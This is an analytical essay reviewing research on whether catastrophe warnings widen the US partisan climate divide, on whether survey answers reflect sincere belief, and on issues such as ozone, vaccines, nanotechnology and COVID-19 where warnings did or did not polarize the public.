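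In the second experiment, researchers tried to change the belief itself. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half on sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". The first group expressed more scepticism about climate change after a dire message.

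With about 22 people in each half, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of almost 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. That margin is more than three times the shift that the geoengineering story produced among hierarchical individualists. Psychologists have also had trouble repeating many results that relied on having people unscramble sentences. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), a team that included Feinberg, called the original studies underpowered. They proposed replications with 6,860 people, nearly 50 times as many as in the two experiments together.

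Even if the effect is real, it is a backlash among people who believe in a just world, not among Republicans. It would widen the party gap only if Republicans held that belief more strongly than Democrats. The result also depends on whether the message offers a remedy. If Campbell and Kay are right about solution aversion, offering one will make a dire warning easier to accept only for people who do not object to the remedy.

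Fear might also fail because it makes people feel helpless. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) drew on research with British participants and concluded that frightening images catch people's attention but tend to leave them feeling distant from the problem or unable to do anything about it. This finding may well describe how some people react, but it cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats react differently.

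By contrast, in a 2018 American experiment, a threatening message about climate change raised people's sense of risk and their intention to take part in activism, and a humorous one also raised activism intentions. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, who describe these results in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, thought findings of this kind needed verifying and repeated the experiment, so the 2018 result should not count for much by itself.

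### A message of doom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of a catastrophe warning, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage from a literary text. One exercise presented scientific facts about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style taken from real news and media sources. Another described recent natural disasters in the participant's own country and asked the participant to write about the effects on their community.

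The researchers then measured belief in climate change on a scale from 0 to 100, using four statements. Only one was about human cause, and the others were that climate change is a global emergency, that it seriously threatens humanity, and that action is necessary to avoid a global catastrophe. The score therefore measures acceptance of a catastrophe warning much more closely than most polls do. Participants also rated nine climate policies and said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. They could then do up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and each completed page paid for a real tree.

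The doom message raised willingness to share a tip about eating less meat and dairy by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, and the increase extended to people who generally did not believe in climate change. But sharing the tip would have taken almost no effort. People who read the doom message did less of the tree-planting task than the control group. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that planting trees may have seemed futile against such an enormous problem. Another possible explanation is that people set aside a fixed amount of time for a survey and had less left for planting trees, since the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest.

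In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) split the results by political outlook, using 51,224 of the participants, from 60 countries. The table compares the doom message with the one about disasters in the participant's own country. A change counts as clear if it was statistically significant compared with the control group.

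| Outcome | Doom message: liberals | Doom message: conservatives | Local disasters: liberals | Local disasters: conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No clear change | No clear change | Up | Up |
| Policy support | No clear change | Down | Up | No clear change |
| Trees planted | Down | Down | Down | Down |

The fall in conservatives' support for climate policy was a backlash that widened their gap with liberals. In the control group, average support was 70.5 out of 100 among liberals and 67.1 among conservatives. The doom message added an estimated 1.7 points to that difference, an increase of about half, though the margin of error runs from almost zero to 3.3 points. Vlasceanu and colleagues found a similar backlash when they divided people by their estimated belief in climate change before the exercise. The doom message reduced policy support among people whose belief was below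 about 65 out of 100; the sample average was 86.

This is the best evidence that catastrophe warnings can drive conservatives away, but it is not strong. The researchers tested whether each of 11 exercises affected liberals' and conservatives' views on policy differently, and only the doom message did. If none of the exercises had a real difference in effect, chance would still produce at least one result this strong about three times in ten. The analysis by initial belief is not independent support because it uses the same participants.

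This analysis counts participants as "conservative" if they are to the right of the median participant in their own country, so its result is not specifically about Republicans. In most countries, climate change divides left and right much less than it does in the United States. American conservatives might react more strongly to warnings of catastrophe because they have heard them from Democrats for decades, or less strongly if they have already made up their minds.

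After the doom message, conservatives' support for policy fell, but their belief did not clearly change, even though most of the belief questions were about danger. Solution aversion would predict more disbelief in the danger. Perhaps some conservatives felt pressured to accept policies they disliked, and objected to that without changing their view of the climate.

The message about local disasters produced the largest average gain in belief of all 11 exercises, 2.3 points. Belief rose among both liberals and conservatives, with no clear difference between them, but the effect on policy support was clear only among liberals. A warning about harm can therefore raise belief on both sides, at least when the harm has already happened nearby. Such a message relies on recorded events, however, and includes no argument about a tail risk.

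Few people seem able to predict which messages will work. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to forecast the American results. Academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of confident advice that messages of doom always backfire or that only fear will rouse people.

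### Later trials and the choice of participants

An earlier trial tested ways to get people who believe in climate change to act and share information. Its analysis excluded sceptics, so it could not detect a backlash among them, and Loh and Ren warned that the same methods might backfire among people who deny climate change. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) put the excluded participants back into the analysis and found no significant backfire at any level of political ideology. The trial tested methods for encouraging climate action in general, so the result is evidence against the idea that any climate message provokes conservatives, but weaker evidence about messages of catastrophe.

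The most recent large American trial also concentrated on action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 approaches. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), 31,324 people took part, and in one exercise they wrote about patriotic reasons for protecting the environment. Positive messages may be better at getting people to join a campaign, but that does not mean that frightening ones push the parties apart, because a warning could recruit nobody and still leave the partisan gap unchanged.

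Adding the word "crisis" to a message appears to make little difference. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* also included a version of its message which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, and this version worked as well as the original but no better. Both versions corrected mistaken ideas about scientific agreement more among right-leaning people than among others, so there was no sign that the stronger wording provoked them. However, saying that scientists agree there is a crisis is milder than describing what might happen.

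### Worst cases and unknown limits

A scientist warning about a tail risk can give the worst case alone, give it as one end of a range, or admit that nobody knows how bad things could get. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) tested all three approaches in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Everyone read that scientists expected global warming to raise the oceans by about 4 feet over the next century. Some also read a worst case, and others read that the rise could be anywhere from 1 to 7 feet.

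Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that reading the full range of predictions, from best case to worst case, raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with reading a single figure. Reading the worst case without the best case had no such effect. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe adds that people who read the full range also thought sea level rise was a more serious problem.

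Both versions mentioned a worst case, so the best case must have made the difference. It may have changed what readers thought of the source. A scientist who volunteers that the rise might be only 1 foot does not seem like the kind Ben assumed, who sounds the alarm whatever the evidence, so the 7-foot figure becomes more credible. Howe and colleagues did not test this explanation, but researchers could easily do so by asking readers whether the scientists seemed to have an agenda.

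Half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects of sea level rise worse "in unpredictable ways". This removed the benefit of giving a range, and the share with high trust fell to 4.9 percentage points below the share among people who had read only the single figure.

That result is a problem for presenting Martin Weitzman's tail-risk argument to the public. Weitzman argued that not knowing how bad things could get is a reason to worry more, but a similar admission made these readers trust scientists less. Warnings about tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet continues by itself, may also reduce trust when scientists cannot say where the threshold lies. The comparison is loose, because a tipping point can also be described as a definite line to stay behind, which may sound less uncertain than an unpredictable storm.

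Howe and colleagues found the same pattern whatever people's party or education. Republicans and Democrats both seemed to gain trust from a range and lose it from an open-ended warning, leaving the gap between them unchanged. But the message had six versions, and only about 200 people read each one, perhaps 70 from each party. A study of that size could easily miss a 20-point difference between the parties' reactions. It can rule out a dramatic backlash among Republicans, but not one as small as the doom message produced among conservatives worldwide.

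## Do survey answers show what people believe?

Almost all the evidence on the climate divide comes from survey answers, and people usually lose nothing by giving a false one. Conservatives who reported less support for climate policy after reading a warning of catastrophe may have changed their minds, or may have wanted to show that they disliked the warning.

A Republican who tells a pollster that the Earth is not warming may be giving a deliberately false answer, which is the clearest form of expressive responding. He may instead have no settled view and guess in his party's favour, because he trusts Republicans more than Democrats or because Republican arguments come to mind first. Or he may have sincerely believed his answer for years. A guess is the hardest of these to interpret, because he is claiming more than he knows but would probably guess the same way when deciding how to vote.

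### Ways of testing sincerity

| Method | Why it might reveal beliefs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | A deliberate falsehood now costs money | People may look up the answer, or give the one they think the researcher wants |
| List experiment | Nobody can see an individual's answer | The results are imprecise |
| Bets on future events | Nobody can look up the answer yet | People can copy a published forecast, and a bet about 2100 pays out too late |
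| Behaviour | A mistaken belief can be expensive | People act as they do for many other reasons |

In a list experiment, people in one random group read four statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another group reads the same four plus a fifth, such as "Humans are the main cause of global warming". If the average counts are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the fifth statement. With 300 people in each group and a typical spread of counts, that estimate has a margin of error of about 16 points. The method also protects people only from embarrassment, so someone who enjoys supporting a party can still do so by changing their count.

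Paying survey respondents for correct answers is an especially unreliable way to find out what they believe about climate. A sceptic may sincerely think climate scientists are wrong but expect a university to mark answers by what scientists say. The sceptic would then give the scientists' answer to earn the money, and would look like someone who had secretly believed it all along.

### The founding experiments

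Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) reported the experiments that made many researchers doubt partisan survey answers in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. In October 2008 they asked 419 Democrats and Republicans factual questions on subjects such as inflation under George W. Bush and American deaths in Iraq. For a random half, each correct answer earned an extra entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. On the eight questions with a clear party gap, this incentive reduced the average difference between the parties' answers from 11.8% of the scale to 5.3%, although the chance of winning was worth only about 17 cents per question.

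Payment cannot be expected to change everyone's answer, and Bullock and colleagues used a simple model to explain why. A Democrat has to choose between an answer that flatters Democrats and one that flatters Republicans. In the formula below, *p* is how likely she thinks the Democratic answer is to be correct, *c* is the satisfaction of supporting her party, and *I* is the payment, measured in the same units as that satisfaction. She gives the Democratic answer if:

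c ≥ (1 + I) × (1 − 2p)

If she thinks the Democratic answer has a 30% chance of being correct and there is no payment, she gives it when *c* is at least 0.4. A payment of 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, so a Democrat whose *c* is 0.6 would switch to the other answer. But if she thinks the two answers are equally likely, the right-hand side is zero whatever the payment. She gives her party's answer because switching would not improve her chance of earning the money.

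The second experiment, in 2012, therefore also offered some people a smaller payment for admitting they did not know. It involved 795 partisans recruited through Mechanical Turk.

| Condition | Average party gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Flat fee | 14.5% |
| Payment for correct answers | 5.8% |
| Payment for correct answers and for "don't know" | 2.8% |

When people were paid for answering "don't know," they chose it 48% of the time. The researchers gave these answers the same score for both parties. If the other answers stayed the same, this scoring alone would reduce a 5.8% gap between the parties to 3.0%, almost exactly what the researchers found. The people who still gave an answer were therefore probably about as partisan as before.

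Bullock and colleagues concluded that party differences over facts "may be more illusory than real", but paying people for correct answers did not make them more accurate. The average answer was 28% of the scale away from the truth whether or not they were paid. If people had known the truth and hidden it, payment should have brought their answers closer to it. Many of them probably had only a vague idea and guessed the rest based on their party.

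One of the 2012 questions asked how much warmer or cooler 2010 had been than the average for 1951 to 1980, according to NASA. The correct answer was 1.1°F warmer. The gap between the parties was 0.40°F in the flat-fee group and 0.08°F among people paid for correct answers. That difference of 0.32°F has a margin of error of about 0.37°F, so it could be due to chance. Before anyone heard about payment, the gap was less than 0.15°F. Republicans' average answer then was about 0.9°F of warming, so as a group they already had a fairly good idea of what NASA reported.

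### The case against widespread insincerity

Malka and Adelman reviewed 12 articles on the subject in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) and found limited and ambiguous evidence of insincerity on divisive matters. The founding studies mostly used questions on which the parties barely differed, and the NASA question asked for a precise figure that few people argue about. Payment tended to have less effect on questions that the parties strongly disputed. The clearest case of deliberate falsehood came from Schaffner and Luks, who showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations. Fifteen percent of Trump voters picked the obviously smaller crowd as the larger one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters.

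Malka and Adelman discuss two studies that included climate questions. In one of them, *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) paid people for correct answers on disputed subjects, including whether scientists agree that humans cause global warming. The party gaps were mostly between 30 and 50 points, and payment reduced them by about a third on average.

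The second study, Peterson and Iyengar's *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, surveyed 1,447 partisans in July 2020, mainly about COVID-19 but also about climate change, immigrant crime, unemployment, gun control and voter fraud. On the subjects other than COVID-19, the average gap was 32 points. According to Malka and Adelman, paying respondents 25 cents reduced this gap by 9 points and paying them $1 reduced it by only 6, so there was no sign that larger payments made answers more honest.

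Before each question, participants chose a news report to read from sources that included Fox News or Breitbart, the Huffington Post, mainstream outlets and experts. Paying them for correct answers did not noticeably change which sources they chose. A Republican who still picks Fox News when a correct answer is worth a dollar presumably trusts Fox News. These choices are better evidence of sincerity than the answers alone, because pretending to trust a poor source would cost the participant money.

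Together, the two studies suggest that payment removes between a fifth and a third of the party gap on disputed facts. If the same were true of Pew's 54-point gap on whether humans are the main cause of warming, about 36 to 44 points would remain. This is only a rough guide, because the results pool climate with other subjects and some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

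Malka and Adelman also argue that insincere survey answers can predict political behaviour better than sincere ones. In the 2008 experiment, people whose answers were one standard deviation more Democratic were 22 percentage points more likely to support Obama. Among people paid for accuracy, the difference was 13 points. Whatever leads someone to support a party in a survey may also lead them to support it in an election. A Republican who privately accepts climate science but votes as if he did not has the same effect on climate policy as a sincere sceptic.

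An experiment by Robbett and Matthews, also covered in the review, helps explain why. Some participants earned money if their own answer was correct, and others if the majority's answer was correct. The party gap was about 5 points when people decided alone and 13 when they voted. One vote rarely decides the result, so voters lose almost nothing by answering out of party loyalty, whereas a person buying a house on the coast has much more reason to be careful.

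### Two studies of the economy that disagree

The most recent tests concern the economy, where Democrats and Republicans switch between optimism and pessimism whenever the presidency changes parties. In a preliminary paper, *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year, in September 2024 and again in March 2025, after Trump had taken office. Some participants would receive a flat $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecasts were.

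When respondents weren't paid for accuracy, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% between the two surveys, and Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement didn't reflect what people believed, and that the rest came mainly from people who were pessimistic about the economy.

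Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025 to predict growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. Among people who could earn $2 for a correct prediction, the difference was 0.38, a reduction small enough to be due to chance.

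Graham also found that the money made people try harder. They spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, yet they remained about as divided. The thoughts they wrote down before answering were much the same with or without payment. This makes it less likely that the incentive failed merely because people ignored it.

The two results may be compatible. Some forecasts in the first study must have been extreme to produce averages of 11.6% and −2.1%, and payment could discourage such forecasts without making pessimists optimistic. When Graham scored the predictions only by whether people expected things to improve, stay the same or get worse, payment did not reduce the party gap. The first study also offered more money and asked only about inflation. Paid participants may also have looked up and copied the same professional forecasts, which would bring the parties' answers closer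 together even if everyone had been sincere.

Neither study provides much direct evidence about survey answers on climate change. People see prices every week but cannot measure the Earth's average temperature themselves. Each election also gives the party out of power a new reason to criticise the economy, whereas the parties' positions on climate change have stayed much the same for years. After long repetition, some answers that began as displays of loyalty may have become sincere beliefs.

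### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in wording can move Republicans' answers about as much as payment does. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real, calling it by one term or the other.

| | "Global warming" | "Climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who said it was real | 87% | 86% |
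| Republicans who said it was real | 44% | 60% |

The party gap was 43 points when the question used "global warming" and 26 when it used "climate change". The term "global warming" may remind Republicans of their opponents. But the first version also described temperatures as "going up" and the second as "changing", so a Republican who thought temperatures naturally rise and fall could honestly have answered the two differently. The experiment shows that the size of the gap depends on how the question is worded, but it doesn't show that anyone lied.

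Kahan argues in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that questions about belief in climate change mostly measure which political side a person is on. In a 2014 survey of 2,000 Americans, people's ratings of climate risk had a correlation of −0.65 with how conservative and Republican they were. The ratings therefore predicted people's politics about as well as party predicted ideology, which had a correlation of 0.64.

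Kahan first used a question about evolution to separate knowledge from identity. When asked whether humans developed from earlier species of animals, a religious person with average science comprehension had about a 30% chance of answering correctly, compared with 80% for a similar nonreligious person. The difference disappeared when the question began "According to the theory of evolution", because religious people knew the theory even though many did not accept it.

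Kahan then wrote a climate test on the same principle. One question asked which gas most scientists believe causes temperatures to rise. Others tested false claims that sound alarming, such as that global warming will increase the risk of skin cancer. People who worry about the environment tend to agree with any statement that makes the danger sound serious, so without these questions they would have scored well even if they knew little. Kahan reports that culturally diverse citizens disagree little about what scientists know about the climate.

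This does not mean that sceptical Republicans secretly believe in human-caused warming, just as being able to explain what Marx thought about profit does not make a student a Marxist. It also does not mean that both sides think scientists agree. Kahan notes elsewhere in the paper that about as many people reject human-caused warming as say there is no scientific consensus on it. Many people apparently know that scientists link carbon dioxide to warming but deny that scientists agree humans are responsible. Asking whether scientists agree is probably too close to the political argument to test knowledge.

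Kahan is also suspicious of polls that find overwhelming support for climate action in both parties. Many people have never thought about the policy they are asked about, so their answers show only what they say when a pollster asks. A poll can therefore understate agreement if its questions provoke party loyalty, or overstate it if the policy is too unfamiliar to have provoked that loyalty yet.

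### Bets and houses

If sceptics are only pretending, they should become much less sceptical when their own money is at stake. Yet in 2005 two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, bet the British climate modeller James Annan $10,000 that the world would be cooler in 2012–17 than in 1998–2003. They lost, but their willingness to bet suggests they meant what they said. People who accept such bets are unusual, though, and these two were not American voters.

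Schlenker and Taylor (2021) found in *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* that the prices of contracts that pay out according to temperatures in American cities had risen in line with climate models' projections. Traders with money at risk evidently expect warming, but the prices cannot be used to compare Republican and Democratic traders. Cerf, Matz and MacIver (2023) found in *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* that betting on climate events made people more concerned, so a betting study may change the beliefs it is supposed to measure.

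Houses are a better test for ordinary people, because a home is usually the most expensive thing they own. *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices? Only If You Believe In It* (Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis, 2020) found that homes likely to be flooded by rising seas sold at a discount in places where more people believed in climate change, relative to places where fewer did. *Partisan Residential Sorting on Climate Change Risk* (Bernstein, Billings and colleagues, 2022) found that Republicans had become more likely to own homes exposed to sea level rise, and Democrats less likely.

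If Republicans' doubts exist only in surveys, it is hard to explain why they would pay full price for a house that the sea will damage. Still, Republicans and Democrats may differ in how much they value a sea view or how long they plan to stay, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. The price evidence is also disputed. Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, used a different method and found little effect of future sea levels on prices.

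House purchases are also weak evidence of how people receive catastrophe warnings, because someone who expects the sea to ruin a house in 2080 may still buy it and plan to sell long before then. Any bet on a tail risk has the same problem. A person who expects civilisation to collapse has little reason to bet on it, since they would have trouble collecting the winnings.

### What people think others believe

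A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Someone who answers a survey sincerely may still keep quiet among friends because of a mistaken second-order belief about those friends. That may be partly why nobody asked Bob Inglis a question at the Republican conference in Utah.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*. Respondents guessed that between 37% and 43% of the country supported several major climate policies, when actual support was between 66% and 80%. Conservatives underestimated support the most. Mildenberger and Tingley (2019) also found in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* that people tend to assume others think as they do.

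These guesses were about the whole country, but a Republican who fears losing friends cares more about what other Republicans think. A person could badly underestimate national support and still judge the party correctly. There is also more to correct on some subjects than on others. In Pew's 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans supported taking part in international climate efforts, so a Republican who thinks nearly all others oppose taking part is mistaken. But only 21% said that humans are the main cause of warming, so telling a Republican who accepts human causation the true figure would confirm that most of the party disagrees.

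Correcting these mistakes can change what people do. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues told a random group of Americans how many others were trying to fight global warming. This group then gave a larger share of a sum of money to a climate charity than people who weren't told, and the effect was strongest among those most sceptical about the threat. A wish to fit in could explain this, as identity-protective reasoning would predict. But the sceptics may also have reasoned that if so many people were worried, the danger was more likely to be real.

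## Issues and countries where warnings did not divide the public

Most of the evidence on the climate divide comes from one issue in one country. Other warnings of danger have divided the public in some cases but not in others. If dislike of regulation or loyalty to a group were enough to cause a split, all of these warnings should have caused one, so comparing them helps show what else is required.

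### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were widely used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and plastic foam. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs turned out to be responsible. As with global warming, the harm was worldwide, ordinary people could not see it, and the proposed remedy was a treaty restricting a profitable industry. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production in stages.

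Many Republicans in Ronald Reagan's administration opposed the treaty. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified records, describes how Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies questioned the science and stressed the cost to American industry, as opponents of climate policy later did. Paul Gigot, a White House fellow, worried that the administration would end up on the same side as Germany's Green Party.

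The treaty's supporters had a strong answer to objections about cost. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. Without a treaty, the courts would probably have forced the government to restrict American producers alone, which would have been worse for the industry. In June 1987 Reagan overruled the treaty's opponents, and the White House chose not to publicise the decision.

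The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*. The industry had resisted until very late. The chairman of the chemical company DuPont refused that same month to stop making CFCs, according to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Three weeks later, the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. The Senate's vote is usually explained by the industry having substitutes, and the prospect of them probably made the vote easier, but the Senate voted before DuPont's announcement.

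Heninger uses the Montreal Protocol to argue that partisanship over the environment was avoidable, but the Senate's unanimous vote for it does not show how Republican and Democratic voters differed. A later amendment is more relevant to climate policy because it limits hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that are powerful greenhouse gases. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*. Treaties need a two-thirds majority and the Senate was evenly divided between the parties, so a good number of Republicans must have voted for a measure against global warming.

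### Two vaccines against cancer

The hepatitis B virus and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, ask why Americans fought over the HPV vaccine but had quietly accepted the one for hepatitis B. State health boards added the hepatitis B vaccine to the vaccines children need for school. By the time of the HPV dispute, more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

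Merck handled its HPV vaccine differently in 2006. It sought fast-track approval, which initially limited the vaccine to girls and women, and then paid for a campaign to persuade state legislatures to require it. The lobbying group it chose was known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Texas's Republican governor, Rick Perry, ordered vaccination for schoolgirls, but the legislature overturned the order after journalists discovered Merck's donations to him. Dozens of states considered a requirement, but only Virginia's legislature passed one.

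Kahan and Landrum argue that without this campaign most parents would have heard about the vaccine from their own doctors. Religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose it if states did not make it compulsory. *Fixing the Communications Failures* (Kahan, 2010) describes an experiment that supports the idea that the messenger mattered. People read arguments from fictional experts whose appearance and publications suggested particular values. When the hierarchical, individualistic expert criticised vaccination and the egalitarian one defended it, readers became more polarized. When the experts swapped arguments, the polarization disappeared.

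But the vaccines differed in other ways. Doctors can give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, whereas a vaccine for 11-year-old girls makes parents think about their daughters' sex lives. Kahan and Landrum describe the two episodes as only a few years apart and date the approval of the hepatitis B vaccine to the late 1990s. But federal health officials had recommended it for all newborns since 1991, when American politics was less partisan.

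Hepatitis B itself is now a better comparison, because the disease and the vaccine have stayed the same. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary in Donald Trump's second administration, has argued that most infants are not at risk. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* (2025), 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said they would be likely to recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household. Days later, a panel Kennedy had appointed voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending it for newborns whose mothers do not have the virus, according to KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025).

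An issue can evidently become partisan after decades of little controversy. But Kennedy cannot be the whole explanation, since newborn hepatitis B vaccination was falling before he took office. The rate fell from 83.5% in early 2023 to 73.2% by August 2025, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Newborn hepatitis B vaccination rates decline amid policy shifts* (2026). Annenberg also had no party breakdown from the 1990s for comparison, so a partisan gap may have existed unnoticed then.

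Republicans are more divided over compulsory vaccination than over vaccines themselves. A poll for Senate Republicans, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), found that 50% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats at least somewhat supported Florida's plan to end vaccine mandates. Yet 60% of Republicans agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines far outweigh the risks. Some people apparently oppose mandates without denying the danger of the diseases, which solution aversion alone would not predict.

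### Nanotechnology and genetically modified food

Nanotechnology, the making of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let researchers study an issue before the parties had taken sides. In December 2006, 81% of Americans in a national sample had heard little or nothing about it. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, describes a study in which about 1,500 people gave their opinion after reading a two-sentence definition. Another 350 also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medicines and cheaper energy, and a paragraph on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles.

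The table shows average ratings from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| White people | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Black people | 2.32 | 2.02 |

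Information did not change the overall average, but it moved the two worldview groups in opposite directions. This suggests that values can divide people without help from party leaders. But the effect was small. After reading the information, the groups differed by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, and the change in the gap between parties could easily have been due to chance. The racial gap grew by slightly more than the worldview gap shifted, so worldview was not the only influence on how people read the paragraphs.

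*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski 2009) reports a later experiment in the same series. Describing nanotechnology as a protection against alarming dangers, such as biological weapons or arsenic in groundwater, made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier. Anxiety about those dangers apparently spread to the technology meant to prevent them.

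Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, although they did not think this inevitable. Drummond and Fischhoff analysed national surveys that ran to 2010 and found that liberals and conservatives did not differ on nanotechnology. Values may have made a division possible, but apparently no politician or campaign brought it about.

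Genetically modified food is harder for cultural cognition to explain. Drummond and Fischhoff found no difference between liberals and conservatives here either. Campaigners had warned about it loudly, large companies stood to lose money, and the obvious remedy was regulation, so the theory would predict that egalitarian communitarians would worry about it and hierarchical individualists would dismiss the danger. Kahan and Landrum reply that risks do not inevitably divide people, and do so only when positions on them become signs of group membership. This is plausible, but researchers need a way to identify such positions before the public divides, or the theory can explain any result.

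### COVID-19

The climate divide took about two decades to develop, while COVID-19 became a partisan issue within months. By July 2020, four months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Peterson and Iyengar were using the disease to study partisan disagreement over facts. Industry had not spent years preparing the public to doubt the science on COVID-19, so a partisan split does not require a long campaign of that kind.

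Unlike global warming, the pandemic disrupted nearly everyone's life at once. Schools and businesses closed, and Trump and Democratic governors argued about the closures every day in an election year. An immediate threat can therefore divide people too. A Republican president's support for a measure does not guarantee that the parties will agree on it. Trump's administration paid for the rapid development of vaccines, yet Republicans became less willing than Democrats to take them. Trump had also played down the disease in public, which gave his supporters a conflicting cue.

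Trust in health agencies has since changed with the party in power. In a KFF survey (2026), 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for information about vaccines. Democrats' trust had fallen nine points in recent months, as the Trump administration changed the recommended vaccine schedule for children. Their trust evidently depends on what an agency says and who runs it, so a fixed difference in respect for experts cannot fully explain the partisan gap.

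### How other countries divide over climate change

In spring 2016, researchers surveyed 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories about their politics, their values and whether they thought humans were causing climate change. The table shows how scepticism correlated with right-wing politics and with the two worldview scales.

| | Left–right politics | Hierarchy | Individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
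| United States | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Australia | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Canada | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| South Korea | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Left–right politics accounted for about 19% of the variation in climate scepticism in the United States, but less than 1% in a typical country. Conservative values alone therefore do not make people reject climate science. The differences between individual countries are less certain, because only about 160 people per country passed an attention check, which gives each correlation a margin of error of roughly 0.15. Political labels also mean different things in different countries. In Australia, scepticism had a correlation of only 0.10 with calling oneself conservative rather than liberal, perhaps because the main conservative party there is the Liberal Party.

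Scepticism was more closely tied to right-wing politics in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. The researchers suggested that companies have more reason to spread doubt, and citizens have more to give up, where the economy depends on fossil fuels. This would fit the United States and Australia. But high-emitting countries also tend to be rich and reliant on cars, and with only 25 data points, a few countries can produce much of the pattern. South Korea has high emissions but no apparent link between politics and scepticism, perhaps because it imports nearly all its fossil fuel and has no large oil industry to defend. Emissions per person may be a poor measure of the industry's political power.

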